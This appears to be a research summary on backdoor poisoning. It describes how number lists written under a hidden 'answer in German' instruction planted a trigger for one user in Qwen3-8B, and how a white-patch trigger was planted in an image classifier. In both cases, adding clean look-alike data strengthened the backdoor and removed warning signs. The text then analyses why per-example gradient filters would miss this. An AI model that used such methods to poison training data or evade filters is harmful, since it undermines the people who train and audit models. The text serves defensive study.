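Researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the numbers, so the training examples contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists the model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user. After training on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else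 in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

They found the same pattern in a small image classifier. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The trained network classified 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. To strengthen the backdoor, the clean data has to resemble the poison in everything except the trigger and the unwanted behaviour.

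When trained on the poison without the clean digits, the network also classified 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7, which any trainer would notice. Adding the clean digits removed that warning sign and made the mistake depend on the patch.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In a simplified version, each example has a large feature for the task and a small one for the trigger. Poisoned examples have features (10, 1) and a target of 1, meaning the unwanted behaviour is present. Clean examples have features (10, 0) and a target of 0.

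If both weights start at zero, the squared-error gradient on a poisoned example is (−10, −1), so training raises the task weight ten times as fast as the trigger weight. Training on poisoned examples alone gives a task weight of about 0.099 and a trigger weight of about 0.0099, so the trigger by itself produces only 1% of the behaviour. Adding clean examples pushes the task weight back to zero. The model can then fit the poisoned examples only by raising the trigger weight to 1, which makes the trigger by itself produce the full behaviour. In effect, the clean gradients cancel the task part of the poisoned gradients and leave the trigger part.

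The first gradient on a poisoned example is (−10, −1) with or without the clean data. A method that scores each example from its own gradient before fine-tuning, as GradSentry does, would therefore give the poison the same scores in both datasets. It might still flag the poison, but the scores can't be used to tell which dataset will create the backdoor. Training a model on a suspicious batch alone could also be misleading, because the backdoor might appear only when the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

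Scores computed during training do depend on the other examples, because those examples change the model. In the simplified regression, the model fits the poison quickly when trained on the poison alone, but more slowly when clean data opposes the change in the task weight. The poisoned gradients therefore stay large for longer when the model trains on both, which could give a filter more time to find them.

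Clarke and colleagues did not test gradient scores. The patched digits have wrong labels, so their gradients should be large at first. The number lists would probably be harder to find, because the model being fine-tuned generated them under a different instruction and may already assign them fairly high probability.

It's also unclear whether the effect would occur under DP-SGD. The main experiments used Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, a smaller model that had learned the German backdoor never answered in German, although those runs may have been too short.
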